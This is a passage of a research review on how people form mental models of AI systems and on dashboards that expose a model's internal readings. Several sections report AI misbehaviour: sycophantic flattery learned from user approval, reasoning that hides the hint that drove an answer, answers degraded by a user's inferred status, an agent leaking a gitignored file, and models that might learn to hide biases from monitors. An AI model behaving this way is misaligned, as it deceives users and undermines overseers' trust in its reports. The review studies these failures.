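Products also differ in what the model receives. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who lists a file of sensitive data in .gitignore, which tells version-control software to leave the file out of the shared code. The programmer may assume that an AI coding agent can't read the file either. If it can, the agent may send the contents to another company. The office workers who thought the door display used their manager's calendar made the same kind of mistake about an input, but it did them very little harm.

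### What users believe

People tend to understand a chatbot through something they already use. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman, Kunde and colleagues studied 24 employees of a large technology company who searched for information with an agentic chatbot, one that can take steps on its own. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a practitioner's summary of the study, 17 of the 24 talked about search and only 9 mentioned ideas such as language models. Many judged an answer by simple features such as its length rather than by the credibility of its sources, and users were highly confident in some wrong answers.

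A language model writes new text, which may not match the pages it links to. People who think of a chatbot as a search engine can miss this because they expect the answer to exist on a page somewhere. People who compare it to a human reader can also wrongly expect the answer to match its sources. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India often assumed that chatbots had "read" and "understood" their sources, and so largely trusted the answers to represent those sources accurately.

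People don't always look at the extra information they are offered. Sixteen of the 24 employees wanted to know more about the chatbot's logic, but five of those 16 never opened the details the interface provided.

People may also trust a system more when their picture of it is simple. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about chatbots that connect to other services. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of chatbots connected to outside companies' services than of chatbots connected to services from the same company, and they trusted the chatbots with outside services more. Wang and colleagues think the simpler picture led to the trust, although interviews can't establish which came first.

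*Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that people had conflicting ideas about how an information-seeking dialog system worked, and that the accuracy of those ideas affected how well their conversations went. Adjusting the system's behaviour to fit users' beliefs made conversations more efficient and more successful. This approach is promising for a system with one job, but it would be harder to apply to a general chatbot, which users may compare to something different for each task.

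### Students and the missing table

In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) followed 36 graduate students through a data science course in spring 2025. The students did their homework in Google Colab, an online code notebook with Google's Gemini model built in. Many assumed that the model had access to the table of data they had loaded. It often didn't, so it wrote code that referred to nonexistent columns. The column names were unobservable to the model in these cases, but the students could easily have supplied them.

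One novice got this error three times, then told the model not to use nonexistent columns and remarked that Perplexity, another AI product, could do that. The novice needed more than five failures to realise that this system worked differently. A more experienced student with a similar error first gave the model a wrong name, then found that the real name began with a # sign. Including it in the request solved the problem.

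The instructor had warned the class about this limit in a 90-minute demonstration and had shown an example of the failure. Even so, one student wrote after the course, "I thought it already has taken the input". The error messages didn't correct this belief because they reported a missing column, which a student would also expect after a badly worded request. Someone who is sure the model has the table will naturally try rewording the request first.

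Students with more technical experience got higher grades on the homework, but self-rated experience with language models made no significant difference. With 36 students, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Familiarity with one product may also give people wrong expectations of the next, as it did for the Perplexity user.

### A lesson that backfired

Teaching people how a model works doesn't necessarily help them catch its errors. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with a program that suggested sentences. Everyone watched a video on how to use the program, and for half of them the video also explained how the program produced its suggestions. The researchers had set the program to put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

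The longer video taught people how the program worked, and those who saw it found the program easier to use. But their letters needed more corrections per word, by 0.67 standard deviations, and they accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the program trusted it too much. The content of the lesson may also have mattered. The program spoiled randomly chosen suggestions, so knowing how it worked could not have helped people predict the mistakes. They also learned from the video that the program filters suggestions before showing them, and some may have concluded that it filtered out errors. The StarCraft II players, who improved after a lesson, had studied explanations that showed what made their helper fail.

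The result also needs to be replicated, because the researchers had found the opposite in a pilot with eight people. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions that people accepted after the basic video contained errors, compared with 11% after the longer one. In the main study, 67% of the people who saw the basic video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the difference.

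### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a language model on everything, so people have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues call the way they do this the human generalization function, written

*b(x | x′, f)*

This is how likely a person thinks model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly, once they have seen its answer to another question, *x′*.

A more capable model can give worse results if people generalise wrongly from what it gets right. Suppose one model answers only arithmetic questions correctly. Another also answers every question on multivariable calculus, but none on single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user of the first model soon learns to ask it only about arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user of the second sees it handle arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assumes that it can do all mathematics, and asks equally often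 about all three topics, so a third of the answers are wrong.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. A program trained on the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

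This result is compatible with the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues, in which people expected an AI that did well on one topic to do well on others. Those participants saw scores on whole sets of questions, while Vafa's saw one answer at a time. One correct answer about a television comedy is weak evidence about arithmetic, and Vafa's participants treated it that way.

The researchers then scored how well people's expectations would match eight real models. The score for each question is

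*yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)*

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A person with a given *α* should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99.

| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
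|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest in the first case and lowest in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the effect is small. The score in the last column depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, and it implies that people would give each of these models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. GPT-4's figure is only a point or two higher than Alpaca's. The researchers also divide each score by its highest possible value, so making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score. It is safer to conclude that people could foresee a strong model's errors no better than a weak one's.

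Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the larger language models of the time still made mistakes on tasks that people find easy. People don't expect these mistakes because they assume that a system which can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. The larger models also gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where older models had avoided the question. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but users still have to guess where the remaining ones are.

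People can also generalise too far from a failure. One of Ma's students wanted labels on a pie chart and got an error. The student concluded that the model could make the chart or the labels but not both, and gave up, although other requests might well have worked.

What people learn about one model may be wrong for another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, looks at the factual questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). If each model answered 80 questions out of 100 correctly, the first would give about 12 wrong answers on the other 20, and the second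 about one. The second model's answers would be right about 99% of the time, so a user could sensibly stop checking them. If the user also stopped checking the first model's answers, about one in eight of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

### Long answers and confident readers

People who can't predict which questions a model will get wrong might still recognise a wrong answer when they read it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three models of the time. Participants read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

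Participants were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a typical participant was more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models computed for their own answers were higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of such pairs, but chatbots don't normally display these numbers.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. One version of the experiment compared long explanations of about 115 words, short ones of 34, and responses that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People's confidence rose with each increase in length. The employees who judged a chatbot's answers by their length were therefore using a poor proxy for accuracy.

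Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers chose unusually many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the two models were right only about half the time. People's estimates might have been closer for ordinary questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

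Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's computed probability, people were better at recognising wrong answers, but they didn't choose more correct answers themselves. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The same may have been true of the people Mozannar and colleagues taught about GPT-3.5-turbo's failures.

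An experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, described in Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test*, suggests that access to AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know something. The researchers chose questions that the AI would probably get wrong. Without AI, participants admitted nearly half the time that they didn't know the answer. With it, most accepted the AI's suggestion, and they became more confident but no more accurate.

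### Approval as a proxy for quality

Like users, developers can't check every answer. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes human approval an outcome proxy for the target, a good answer.

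Human ratings are a less reliable measure of accuracy when people prefer to hear that they are right. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues of five AI assistants. All five tended towards sycophancy, which means matching a user's apparent beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Human raters sometimes preferred a convincing answer that confirmed a belief to an accurate one, and models trained to imitate the raters sometimes scored the convincing answer higher too.

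An example with invented numbers shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose that 100 people ask for an opinion of their business plans, and 60 of the plans are bad. Owners of good plans approve of 90% of honest replies, but owners of bad plans approve of only 40%. Honest replies then get

40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.4 = 60 approvals.

If 60 out of 100 plans are bad, and users approve of praise 90% of the time regardless of the plan's quality, a model that praises every plan gets 90 approvals but is wrong about 60 plans.

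*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought that this had weakened another signal that limited sycophancy. Before the launch, the new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it.

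The user trial couldn't have been a good safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the buttons. A hospital that checked its risk scores against the cost of care would have missed its problem for the same reason.

Outcome proxies are usually hard for users to discover, but users can test for this one. A person can ask the model for its opinion of a plan while presenting themselves as its author, then ask again in a new conversation as someone who doubts it. If the opinion changes with the asker, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the plan is good. The child protection workers who ran their tool twice, once with a relative included and once without, used much the same method.

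### Companions that seem to change

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing relationship. It may remember a user's troubles for months and adopt their way of speaking. Fabes and colleagues accept that the companion's behaviour changes, but argue that users misunderstand what has changed.

They distinguish constitutive change, which alters what does the processing, from configurative change, which alters something external that anyone can edit. A person who spends months in a relationship changes constitutively, because experience alters the brain. The AI companion's network normally stays the same. Before each reply, the software gives the network the recent conversation and stored notes about the user, and the network processes all of this text afresh. A timer prompts the model to write even its good-morning messages.

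The two ideas lead to different predictions:

| What happens | If the companion itself has changed | If only the stored text has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The company deletes the stored notes | It still responds as someone who knows the user | It responds as it did at the start |
| The user opens a new session without the history | It recognises the user | It treats the user as a stranger |
| The company replaces the model but keeps the notes | It loses what it had learned | It has the same facts, but its manner may change |

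On most days, none of these things happens and both ideas predict the same behaviour, so a user could hold the wrong one for years. Fabes and colleagues worry that someone who thinks the relationship has changed their companion may also infer that it cares about them, and may become more dependent on it.

Fabes and colleagues weaken their argument by defining an AI as the whole deployed system, including the software that stores information about the user. By that definition, the companion does change in a lasting way when its notes change, and a user is right to believe so. The mistake is to treat the change as evidence of feelings. Their account is also conceptual, and they acknowledge that little research has tested it directly. Researchers don't yet know how many users make this mistake, or whether explaining the stored notes would correct it.

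### Can a model explain itself?

A user puzzled by a language model's answer can ask the model how it reached the answer. No other system in these studies can be questioned this way, and it would be an easy way to build a mental model if the replies were accurate.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model's explanations of its answers don't describe how it produced them. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts more text, as it did for the answer, without using a record of the calculations that produced the answer. If the model has no access to that information, its explanation can match those calculations only by luck. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't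 solve this problem.

Two New York lawyers filed a legal brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were.

Sarkar's conclusion depends on the premise that the model has no access to its earlier processing. The model does lack access to its training data, but it may have some access to how it processed the question. When it writes an explanation, it draws on internal representations of the preceding text, which can include traces of that processing. Accurate self-reports are therefore possible in principle, and whether models give them has to be measured. Sarkar cites several studies that found self-explanations unreliable and one that found them about as good as LIME at identifying which input words mattered.

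Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it is a better candidate for an explanation than text written afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning reports what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning justified the answer on different grounds. These accounts were also longer on average than the ones that mentioned the hint, which could mislead readers if they find long explanations more convincing.

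Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may be different for current ones. The researchers also planted the hints, so the test doesn't show that most reasoning is misleading when there is no hint. But a user's own opinion is a very common hint. Suppose a user writes that they think a contract is valid, and the model agrees because they said so. If its reasoning cites only clauses of the contract, the user will believe that the clauses decided the matter, and will have learned a wrong functional model from the system's own explanation.

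Sarkar thinks these statements are still useful for judging an answer, for example when they give arguments for and against it. He suggests that a chatbot should warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer such arguments. He regards links to sources as true explanations because they come from outside the model. A link lets readers check a claim only if they open it, and CNTI's interviewees largely assumed that the answer matched the source.

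People rarely explain their own behaviour in terms of neurons, but their explanations are still useful when they help others predict what they will do. A model's explanation can be useful in the same way without describing any internal mechanism. If a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's income as the reason, the user can raise the income, change nothing else and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still rejects the application after several such attempts, income was probably not the deciding factor. Few people will do this for every answer, which is one reason researchers have built dashboards that display a model's internal state.

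## Trials of interfaces that show what a system measures

A dashboard can save users from having to run their own experiments on a system. Other interfaces do something similar by listing what a system has detected or what information it lacks. The case for showing people this rests on three premises:

1. A user who knows the proxy can foresee where it will differ from the target.
2. A display can teach the user what the proxy is.
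3. The benefit outweighs the harm from distraction, false assurance and gaming, which means changing the proxy without changing the target.

Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt the first two. Office workers who saw the inputs to the display outside their manager's door soon forgot most of them. People who could see an apartment-price formula, and therefore the proxy, still stayed too close to its inflated prices. But neither study was designed to warn people about the gap between a proxy and its target, and some later trials come closer to doing that.

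### Reminders about missing information

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model received only five of them. The researchers withheld the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. With all eight facts, the model's accuracy would have been about 81% instead of 70%.

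One group got no information about the three missing facts. A second group got a notice at the start that named them. A third got the same notice, plus a reminder with every house that highlighted the missing facts in yellow. All participants learned the true price after each prediction for the first 12 houses, but not for the last 12. The researchers chose the houses so that always guessing higher than the model wouldn't work.

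The constant reminders changed how people combined the information. In that group, the model's price and the three missing facts alone explained participants' predictions with about half as much error as without reminders. This change came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. When reminded, they tended to start from the model's price and adjust it, while people with the same experience who weren't reminded seemed to rely less on the model, and some ignored it.

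The adjustments didn't make people significantly more accurate overall:

| Group | How much closer than the model to the true price, on average |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| One notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice and constant reminders | $20,226 |

Among less experienced people, those who got only the initial notice made slightly but significantly larger errors than those who got no notice. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the notice lowered their trust in the model without helping them correct it. People who saw a reminder with every house didn't have this problem, perhaps because each reminder showed them which facts to adjust for.

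The reminders may have added little because participants could manage without them. Across the three groups, 80% said they had taken at least one of the missing facts into account. Participants had only eight facts to look at and 12 true prices to learn from. Child protection workers have hundreds of facts to consider and may never find out whether a decision was right, so a reminder might help them more, but that would need its own trial.

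The study also illustrates how telling people what a model lacks could mislead them. Heating predicts house prices well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other inputs already carried most of the same information. For example, old houses often have old heating, and the model's inputs included the year each house was built. A user who lowers the estimate because of the heating may be repeating an adjustment the model has already made. Participants didn't seem to do this, but they had little opportunity to, since 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating.

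### Models built from named concepts

Some systems make their proxies visible by design. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first detects a set of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those concepts alone. To identify a sparrow, it might look for a striped chest and a white throat. If *g* is the part that detects concepts in an input *x*, and *f* is the part that turns concepts into a prediction, the output is

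*y = f(g(x))*

A user who thinks the model has missed the striped chest can switch that concept on and see what *f* predicts instead.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested such models on 705 people. One study used legitimate and fraudulent emails, and the other used photographs of two sparrow species. Each model had six concepts, which for the emails included time pressure and a request to do something with an attachment. These are proxies for fraud, since a genuine message from a bank can be urgent too. Each person judged ten items, two of which the model had got wrong, and received no feedback.

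| What people saw with each email | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 76% |
| The model's answer | 81% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% |

The three groups with AI didn't differ significantly overall. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This supports the first premise, although the difference was barely significant and each person saw only two such emails.

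Seeing the concepts could have helped participants catch two kinds of mistake. The model may have detected time pressure in an email that had none, which is a measurement error. Or it may have correctly detected time pressure in a legitimate email, in which case the measurement was right but the proxy was misleading. The overall figures don't separate the two, and only catching the second kind would show that people can foresee where a proxy fails.

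Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concept models help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively use the controls. The last condition is less certain because people chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier studies, in which 12 clinicians diagnosed skin conditions and 104 people played blackjack with the help of concept models. Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and their trust was sometimes misplaced. People needed several interactions to understand how the model reached its decisions, but only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could change the concepts ever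 did.

People can also follow only a limited number of concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 125 people, who recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts, but 57% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, while some methods use hundreds. Even with 8 concepts, participants predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time, only slightly better than the 60% with example pictures.

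The same paper found a more basic problem with methods that add concepts to a finished model. These methods compare the model's outputs with concepts that people have labelled in a separate set of pictures, and the choice of pictures can completely change the explanation. For the same model, the concepts that best explained the label "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when one set was used, but were a plaything and a road when another was used. Users could therefore learn the wrong proxy from a display based on such a method.

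### Gauges for a chatbot

Researchers have to look for concepts inside a finished general chatbot, because nobody builds one from a short list of named concepts. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, proposed doing this and displaying the results beside the conversation, like the fuel gauge and speedometer in a car. They thought it would be useful in most chatbots to show how the system represents the user and how it represents itself, for example whether it is writing fact or fiction.

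The idea came partly from a conversation in Portuguese, which often requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. When Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal work event, it recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. It switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress, according to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*. In English, she would not have seen either guess about her gender.

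Viégas and Wattenberg argued that even an unreliable gauge can be informative. A Tesla's screen sometimes shows the surrounding cars jumping between lanes while the driver waits at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the car doesn't model the road perfectly. They called their proposal "tentative and untested".

The following year, their group built a prototype called TalkTuner, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, describe. It displays a chatbot's apparent guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The researchers obtained the readings in four steps:

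1. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known characteristic, such as being female.
2. They gave each conversation to the chatbot and added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is".
3. They recorded the chatbot's activations at the end of that sentence. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and there were 5,120 of them at each layer.
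4. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the characteristic from those numbers.

The probe has the form

*p = σ(θ · x)*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *θ* is a list of weights learned from the conversations, and *σ* turns the weighted sum into a probability. When a user changes a guess to "male", for example, the software pushes the activations towards "male" by adding a fixed list of numbers to them while the chatbot writes its answer.

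The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on artificial conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. With real people, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over whole conversations, their accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. The artificial conversations may be part of the reason, because the researchers had told the language models to make each one reflect the user's gender, which could easily encourage stereotypes.

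A dashboard that shows a chatbot's guesses about the user can also help when a guess is wrong, because the user needs to know what the chatbot is responding to in order to predict its answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the system was treating him as a woman, which explained the suggestions.

There is good evidence that these internal representations affect the answers. When the researchers changed one, GPT-4 could identify the setting from the answers for at least 93% of the questions. In one test, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the user's status was set to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. However, the probes that worked best for changing answers weren't the ones that gave the most accurate readings, so the readings a user sees are related to what drives the answers but don't match it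 exactly.

In the user study, 19 people asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Most were students or researchers, and most had technical backgrounds. Nearly half noticed biased answers when they used the controls. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, lowered the socioeconomic setting, and got an eight-day trip. Three found that they got more detailed answers as a man. Participants rated their wish to see the readings at 6.1 out of 7 on average, although five found the readings uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy.

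Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed who they were. This is a questionable basis for trust, since a chatbot can correctly guess someone's age and still give them bad travel advice. The study shows that people can discover a hidden influence when they can change one setting and compare the results, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the dashboard helped anyone predict the chatbot's answers.

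### Previewing a chatbot's personality

Many people now write their own system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that previews the result before the conversation starts. For each trait, such as empathy, they told a small open model to show the trait in some answers and its opposite in others. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction, *b*, for the trait. The score for a new system prompt is

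*s = (a · b) / ‖b‖*

where *a* is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and ‖*b*‖ is the length of *b*. The score measures how far the activations point in the direction of the trait. The tool rescales the scores and displays them as a circular chart with longer wedges for stronger traits.

Eighty people used the system to design a chatbot for emotional support. Before anyone saw a chart, they all predicted how strongly each trait would appear. Their predictions were significantly off on 11 of 15 traits and tended to be too optimistic. For example, participants expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores showed.

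Some of that error may come from how the researchers asked. Participants rated honesty and sycophancy on a single scale from 0 to 10, so each trait had only half the scale, and the researchers then stretched the answers to match the scores. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. The scores also varied in quality. When another model wrote prompts with a requested level of each trait, the scores explained 90% of the variation for the best trait but only 34% for hallucination, or making things up. Even so, people's predictions rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits.

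Only some participants then saw the chart. They rated it 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it made no significant difference to how often they revised their prompts, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour. After the conversation, they trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.6 versus 5.1 out of 7). The increase in trust from before to after the conversation didn't differ significantly between the groups, so even this effect is uncertain.

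The study couldn't show whether the chart improved people's predictions, because everyone made them before seeing it. A larger trial, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), did test this. Its 246 participants chatted with a bot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. In a second session, some saw no chart, some saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and some saw a chart that changed after every message.

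People with either chart gave ratings 0.36 standard deviations closer to the bot's average scores, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32. People who never saw a chart became more confident that they could predict the bot but were no more accurate.

This is the best evidence for the second premise, but it provides little evidence about the first, because the researchers graded participants' ratings against the same scores the charts displayed. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and couldn't copy a single reading. But a person who watches a number for ten minutes can estimate its average without learning anything else about the bot.

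One participant asked for advice on making friends, ignored the chart, and found the bot "very kind and empathetic". The study counted this as a large error because the empathy score had been negative throughout, but the replies did read as supportive. The score is a proxy for how the bot behaves, so reading a reply may be a better way to judge whether it is kind. The researchers had checked that the scores matched the trait levels requested in system prompts, but not that they matched people's judgments of the replies in these conversations.

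The score could still be useful for behaviour that isn't visible in the text. For example, a user can't easily tell from a polite answer whether the bot would have agreed with the opposite opinion. To test whether a high sycophancy score predicts this, researchers could ask the bot the same question on behalf of users with different views, and see whether people with the chart are better at predicting which answers will change.

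### Distraction, false assurance and gaming

The third premise is the hardest to test because the harms depend on the setting. In the chatbot trials, participants only had to talk to the bot and watch how it behaved. A display that helps in those conditions could annoy someone trying to finish work and endanger someone driving. Google PAIR recommends stating a product's main limits at the start and giving people brief information when they need it. It also advises designers to explain the benefit rather than the technology. Naming a proxy is compatible with that advice, since "this alarm responds to closed eyelids" doesn't describe any technology.

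Evidence is mixed on whether these displays give users false assurance. The personality preview may have raised trust without improving anything else, and the clinicians and blackjack players sometimes trusted their concept models too much. But in the later chatbot trial, the people who became overconfident were those without a chart. People may feel reassured just because a display is there, or seeing it may make them realize how much they had been guessing.

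Whether people game a system depends on who knows the proxy and what they want. A person who relies on the system has no reason to game it, but a person whom it restrains or evaluates may have one, as the driver in Philadelphia probably did. Revealing the proxy is most dangerous when people can easily change it without changing the target, and does little harm when the only practical way to change it is to improve the target. Secrecy is also an imperfect defence, since child welfare workers discovered many of their tool's inputs without being told.

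Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a readout could help a malicious user steer a chatbot towards harmful output. They compare the readout to a speedometer, which may tempt some drivers to see how fast they can go but is still worth having. A later version of the essay, *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), adds that speedometers also make speed limits practical, and that dashboards could likewise lead to standards for AI. A standard would give developers a reason to improve the reading, even when doing so doesn't improve the system's behaviour. Some participants at a workshop Weaver describes worried that models under scrutiny might learn to hide their biases.

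### Three warnings for a drowsy driver

The drowsiness alarm from the start of this report shows what these findings might mean for a design. What follows is reasoning from an invented example, and no trial has tested it. Suppose the car could give one of three warnings:

| Warning | What the driver could predict | What the driver would have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Drowsiness detected" | An alarm when drowsy and silence when alert | That the alarm can be wrong, and when |
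| "Drowsiness warning: eyelids closing" | An alarm whenever their eyelids close, for any reason | That low sun will make them squint |
| "Drowsiness warning: eyelids closing. Low sun can cause false alarms" | More false alarms while the sun is low | Other causes of squinting, such as smoke or dry eyes |

A driver who takes the first warning literally will foresee none of the alarm's errors. The second warning gives the driver enough information to expect false alarms in low sun, but the apartment experiments suggest that many drivers wouldn't make the connection without a message pointing it out. The third warning states the connection when the driver needs it.

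Better predictions might still lead to a worse decision if the driver ignores every alarm in low sun, since 8 of those 48 alarms are correct. It makes sense to stop when

*chance of being drowsy × harm of driving on while drowsy > cost of stopping*

With a chance of one in six, stopping is worthwhile if the harm it could prevent is more than six times as bad as the delay. A few minutes at a rest area is a minor inconvenience compared with the risk of a crash, so most drivers should probably stop even in low sun. A warning that mentions false alarms could therefore do harm unless it also tells the driver what to do.

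One option is to ask the driver about something the alarm can't measure: "Low sun can cause false alarms. Did you sleep badly?" In low sun, the alarm sounds in 80% of drowsy intervals and 40% of alert ones, so when it sounds, it doubles the odds that the driver is drowsy. A driver who slept four hours and already thinks there is a 50% chance they are drowsy should raise that to 67%. This assumes that a bad night affects the alarm only by making the driver drowsy. If it also makes their eyes sore and makes them squint more, the alarm is weaker evidence of drowsiness than the calculation suggests.

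If the car can detect when the sun is low, its makers could also make the alarm less sensitive at those times without telling the driver. This would remove some false alarms, but probably some of the eight correct ones too. The better choice depends on whether the driver has information the car lacks and is alert enough to use it.

None of the three warnings helps a driver who is drowsy but has their eyes open, because the alarm stays silent and no message appears. Drivers can only learn about these cases in advance.
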